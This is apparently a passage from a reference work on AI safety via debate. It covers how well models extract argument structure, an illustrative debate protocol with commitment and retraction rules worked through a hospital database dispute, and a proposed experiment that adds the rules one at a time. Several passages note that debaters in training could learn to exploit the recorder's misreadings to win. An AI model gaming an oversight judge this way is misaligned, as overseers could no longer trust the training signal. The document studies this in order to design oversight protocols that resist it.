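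Models and people also differ on when two texts mean the same thing. In an example from *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), a model distinguished an "islamist identity" from an "islamic identity", while human annotators had treated the two phrases as equivalent. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), by contrast, model judges struggled to notice when a summary had changed the meaning of a dialogue, perhaps because they tolerated such changes more than the annotators did.

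Speakers can also commit themselves to things they only imply, as *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) emphasises. If someone asks Paul whether his car is safe and he answers that nobody has been hurt in it, he implies that it is. He could deny this later if his commitment store held only his literal statements, but including implications may attribute claims to him that he never meant to make.

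One solution is to ask the speaker. *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) describes a system in which a language model records what a person has asserted and denied, and points out apparent conflicts. The person can retract a statement, refine it or contest the conflict. Only conflicts that the person accepts become part of the permanent record of what follows from what. This works when the speaker wants a coherent position. A debater trying to win has a reason to contest every damaging entry, so the final decision cannot be left to the debater.

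### Finding the attacks

A program that computes a winner from an argument graph also needs data on which statements attack or support which. *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models identify these relations in three collections of conversations. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B, one of the better models, when it was given five examples.

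| Conversations | Proposed links that were right | Real links found |
|---|---|---|
| BBC *Question Time* debates | 44% | 22% |
| Reddit comments on US presidential debates | 41% | 17% |
| A collaborative mystery game | 27% | 8% |

The models could usually distinguish support from attack once they had linked the right two statements. Finding which statements were connected was harder, especially when they were far apart or the connection was implicit.

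*Swiss4Arg* (2026) tests a more recent model, GPT-5.4, which scored a macro-F1 of 0.54 at sorting German text into claims, premises and other material. SwissBERT, a much smaller specialised model, scored 0.87. This suggests that many of GPT-5.4's errors came from not knowing the annotators' conventions. But even for statements they had labelled correctly, both models identified a link's type and target together in at most 48.5 per cent of cases.

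Some errors are avoidable. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), rephrasing the prompt and taking a vote raised accuracy and F1 by 2 to 8 per cent. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, record an attack or support only if the model's probability for it exceeds the combined probability of the alternatives by a set margin. With a margin of 0.6, that probability must be above 80 per cent. This excludes doubtful links but misses more real ones.

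The graph's format can also lose information. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) describe an optional stage that merges statements if they paraphrase each other or belong to one chain of reasoning, such as a conditional and its consequence. Merging makes the diagram easier to read but may hide the step that an opponent wants to challenge. Their graphs also exclude loops, so they could not represent the tie between the brochure and the magazine in the dispute about Paul's car.

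A new system would probably make fewer errors, because all these models are behind the current best and most of the texts were ordinary conversations rather than debates written to be easy to record. But even a much lower error rate could change results.

### How one misreading changes the winner

Suppose Olga says, "I accept that your car is safe on a dry road, but most accidents happen in the rain." The platform's rules allow only one label per sentence. If the model labels this one *concede* and matches it to Paul's opening claim that his car is safe, the debate ends and Paul wins. If the model labels it *claim*, the debate continues and Olga may win.

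Missed links do similar damage. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) notes that errors in identifying relations carry over into the graph. The full graph for Paul's car, with seven arguments and seven attacks, puts his claim in the grounded extension, but removing any one of three particular attacks means the claim is no longer accepted. If a model finds each attack with 90 per cent probability, independently of the others, and invents none, his claim gets the right status only about 76 per cent of the time.

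Small error rates also add up. A model that reads 98 per cent of sentences correctly has only a 45 per cent chance of reading all 40 sentences of a debate correctly. Many mistakes will not affect the outcome, but a debater in training will learn to write sentences that the model misreads in the debater's favour.

### An illustrative protocol

The following protocol is an untested illustration made for this reference. Alice defends a claim and Bob disputes it. The debaters label their own moves, so less free text has to be translated into formal moves. A separate model, the recorder, checks the labels and keeps the commitment stores. A program checks quotations and decides which moves are legal.

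- **Moves.** A debater can *claim*, ask *why*, give reasons with *since*, *concede*, *retract* or *pass*. It can also ask what a term means (*clarify*) or answer such a request (*define*), a pair that Shaheen and colleagues include in a similar form in their inquiry game. There is no *question* move, because models confuse it with *why*. Each move has a label, at most 40 words of text and the number of the statement it answers.
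- **Commitments.** A *since* move commits the speaker to the premises, the conclusion and the step between them. Silence commits nobody. A definition applies everywhere the speaker has used the term.
- **Retraction.** Alice can retract anything except the main claim, and Bob anything except his denial of it. Whoever retracts a statement loses every argument that relied on it. Changing a definition withdraws the speaker's own statements that used the term, and the speaker has to restate any that are still needed. Concessions are final, but they keep the meaning the term had at the time.
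- **Burden of proof.** Alice loses if the claim remains unsettled. Each debater must support its own premises when challenged, except quotations from agreed documents, and can ask *why* three times.
- **Standard of proof.** Alice wins only if the judge gives her claim a probability of at least 90 per cent. This suits a decision in which accepting a false claim does nine times as much harm as accepting a true one does good.
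- **Relevance.** An attack or a *why* must change who is ahead on Prakken's running score. The other moves are exempt, but each debater can ask for only two definitions.
- **End.** The debate ends when the debater who is behind passes, or after 12 turns. An attack or a *why* does not count if the other side has no turn left to answer it.
- **Corrections.** Either debater can contest an entry in the record before the next turn. A second model then reads the text, and if the two models disagree, the judge sees both readings.
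- **The judge's task.** The judge sees what each side has conceded, which points are unanswered and the original wording of the steps still in dispute, then estimates the probability that the claim is true.

### A dispute about a database

Suppose a hospital is choosing a database. Alice defends the claim that it keeps every confirmed record if the power fails, where a confirmed record is one that the database has told the user it has saved. Both debaters can quote the manual and the configuration file. The following propositions come up:

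1. The database keeps every confirmed record if the power fails.
2. It logs every record before confirming it.
3. Every logged record survives a power failure.
4. It copies the log from memory to disk once a second (configuration file).
5. A power failure erases the memory.
6. It writes every record to disk before confirming it.
7. Every record on the disk survives a power failure.
8. It confirms a record as soon as the log in memory has received it (manual).

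The table shows the contents of the stores after each turn, except for the definition in force and the step from premises to conclusion in each *since* move.

| Turn | Moves | Alice's store | Bob's store | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice: *claim* 1 | 1 | empty | Alice |
| 2 | Bob: *why* 1 | 1 | empty | Bob |
| 3 | Alice: 1 *since* 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3 | empty | Alice |
| 4 | Bob: *clarify* "logged" | 1, 2, 3 | empty | Alice |
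| 5 | Alice: *define* "logged" as received by the log, in memory or on disk | 1, 2, 3 | empty | Alice |
| 6 | Bob: *concede* 2; not-3 *since* 4 and 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4, 5, not-3 | Bob |
| 7 | Alice: *define* "logged" as written to disk; 1 *since* 6 and 7 | 1, 6, 7 | 2, 4, 5, not-3 | Alice |
| 8 | Bob: *concede* 7; not-6 *since* 4 and 8 | 1, 6, 7 | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, not-3, not-6 | Bob |
| 9 | Alice: *pass* | 1, 6, 7 | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, not-3, not-6 | Bob |

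Alice changes the definition on turn 7. In a free-text debate, she could write that a record is logged once it is on the disk, and that a power failure does not erase a disk. This sounds like a good answer, because Bob has already conceded that the database logs every record before confirming it, and the new definition seems to rescue Alice's other premise. But her first definition makes 2 true and 3 false, and her second makes 3 true and 2 false. As in the debate about primes "between 5 and 10", neither meaning supports the whole argument.

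Under the protocol, the new definition withdraws statements 2 and 3. Alice can reach her conclusion only by restating statement 2 with the new meaning, which gives statement 6. Bob's concession does not cover statement 6, so he can attack it. The judge then has to decide whether two quoted lines show that the database can confirm a record before writing it to disk. They do, so Alice loses.

The example assumes the recorder notices the change. The loose test in *BALAR* would probably miss it, because 3 in its original sense entails 7 and neither contradicts the other. If the recorder took Alice's answer on turn 7 as a new reason for 3, the record would show one premise conceded and the other defended. Bob could contest the entry, but he would have to notice the mistake and persuade a second model of it.

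### What each rule costs

| Rule | Failure it targets | Cost | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled moves | Objections get lost in prose | Debaters have less freedom to explain | The recorder catches false labels |
| Commitments | A debater denies or drops an earlier claim | Honest slips stay on the record until the speaker retracts them | The recorder can tell when two sentences mean the same |
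| Binding definitions | A word changes its meaning | Honest refinements of a term also take up turns | The opponent asks about the right word |
| Retraction at a price | Debaters defend known mistakes or abandon claims freely | A debater can still waste turns on premises it will withdraw | The record shows which arguments relied on which premises |
| Final concessions | A critic agrees first and attacks later | Debaters may become reluctant to concede | Debaters understand what they are conceding |
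| Burden on Alice | A debater profits from leaving the question unsettled | The overseer rejects some true claims | Rejecting a claim is safer than accepting it |
| 90 per cent standard | A slightly better case wins | More true claims fail | The judge's probabilities are well calibrated |
| Relevance | Side issues use up turns | Useful indirect questions become illegal | The running score reflects genuine attacks |
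| End rule | Debaters stall or save a challenge for the last turn | A long but sound argument may run out of turns | A debater that passes has nothing better to offer |
| Corrections | The recorder misreads a sentence | Debaters can contest accurate entries to cause delay | The two models make different mistakes |
| Narrow task for the judge | The judge overlooks an unanswered point | The judge may miss relevant context | The debate has reached the step that matters |

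The commitment rules are probably the most fragile, because they depend on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and several other rules depend on that judgement too. None of the rules helps if both debaters miss a flaw, or if the argument is too large for either to check.

### A formal verdict or a record for the judge

A program could name the winner from the running score alone. In the database dispute, it would choose Bob after turn 9 without anyone reading the text. The debaters would know exactly how it decides, but one misreading by the recorder could reverse the result, and training would push the debaters to exploit such errors. If a judge decides instead, using the record only as a guide, the judge can check doubtful entries against the original text but may also ignore the record and side with the better writer.

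The experiments by Han and colleagues give some support to each approach. Their formula predicted debate outcomes better than a language model that read the same graph. In fact-checking, which is closer to an overseer's task, the formula did worse than a method that gave a model the grounded extension whenever that extension left out any argument. This method scored higher than the formula in five of six comparisons, by up to 8.9 points, and tied in the other.

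A record may help weak judges most. On the changing logic problems, He and colleagues gave models only the premises still in force. They scored each model by how often it had answered every question correctly up to a given point, averaged over seven such points. With the record, the small Qwen2.5-7B improved from 0.085 to 0.396, passing the 0.345 that GPT-4o scored without one. In long open-ended conversations, the record scored 0.249 on questions involving a revised premise, compared with 0.202 for ordinary retrieval of earlier passages. On the other questions, retrieval scored slightly higher, at 0.353 to the record's 0.347. Nobody in these tests was trying to mislead the model that kept the record.

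For now, I would let the judge decide and have the program compute a separate verdict. When the two disagree, the overseer can check the record for a misreading before using either verdict as a training signal.

### Adding the rules one at a time

An experiment could show which rules are worth keeping. Its questions should have verifiable answers, such as whether a program works, and the judge should see all the material. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* provides two baselines, consultancy and a judge who sees only the answer. Both people and weaker models should act as judges, because Carro and colleagues found that the two groups respond differently to debate.

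The experiment would start with free-text debate and add one rule at each step, keeping the questions, the debaters and the total number of words the same. The main measure would be the judge's macro-F1 for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Each rule also needs its own measure.

| Step | Rule added | Additional measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labelled moves and a record for the judge | Answered objections that the judge treats as unanswered, and the reverse | No gain over free text with an ordinary summary of the same length |
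| 2 | Commitments and retraction | Losses by honest debaters after a slip | Honest debaters lose more wins than dishonest ones do |
| 3 | Binding definitions | Wins by debaters instructed to shift a term | These debaters win as often as before |
| 4 | Final concessions | Accurate concessions per debate | Debaters stop conceding and the judge becomes no more accurate |
| 5 | Burden and standard of proof | Total harm from accepting false claims and rejecting true ones | No less harm than when the judge applies the same threshold without the rules on production |
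| 6 | Relevance rule | Decisive arguments among the blocked moves | Judges do better when they can see the blocked moves |
| 7 | End rule | Accuracy for a given number of words | A fixed number of turns works as well |
| 8 | Formal verdict in place of the judge | Wrong verdicts that result from a misreading | The judge with the record is more accurate |

The first step needs the comparison with an ordinary summary because a gain from the record might otherwise only show that judges benefit from a shorter text. Researchers should also have people correct the record in a sample of debates. This would show whether a rule fails because of translation errors, which correcting the record would fix, or because the rule itself is faulty.

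Researchers would need about 1,250 independent debates in each condition to detect an increase in accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent with 80 per cent power, or roughly 2,000 if they correct for eight comparisons. Using the same questions in every condition should reduce these numbers.

A rule may work only in combination with another, so the order of the steps could hide some effects. Researchers should also test the complete protocol with each rule removed in turn. They should then repeat the comparisons after training the debaters to win, since a rule that helps with untrained debaters may fail once debaters have learned how the recorder misreads them.
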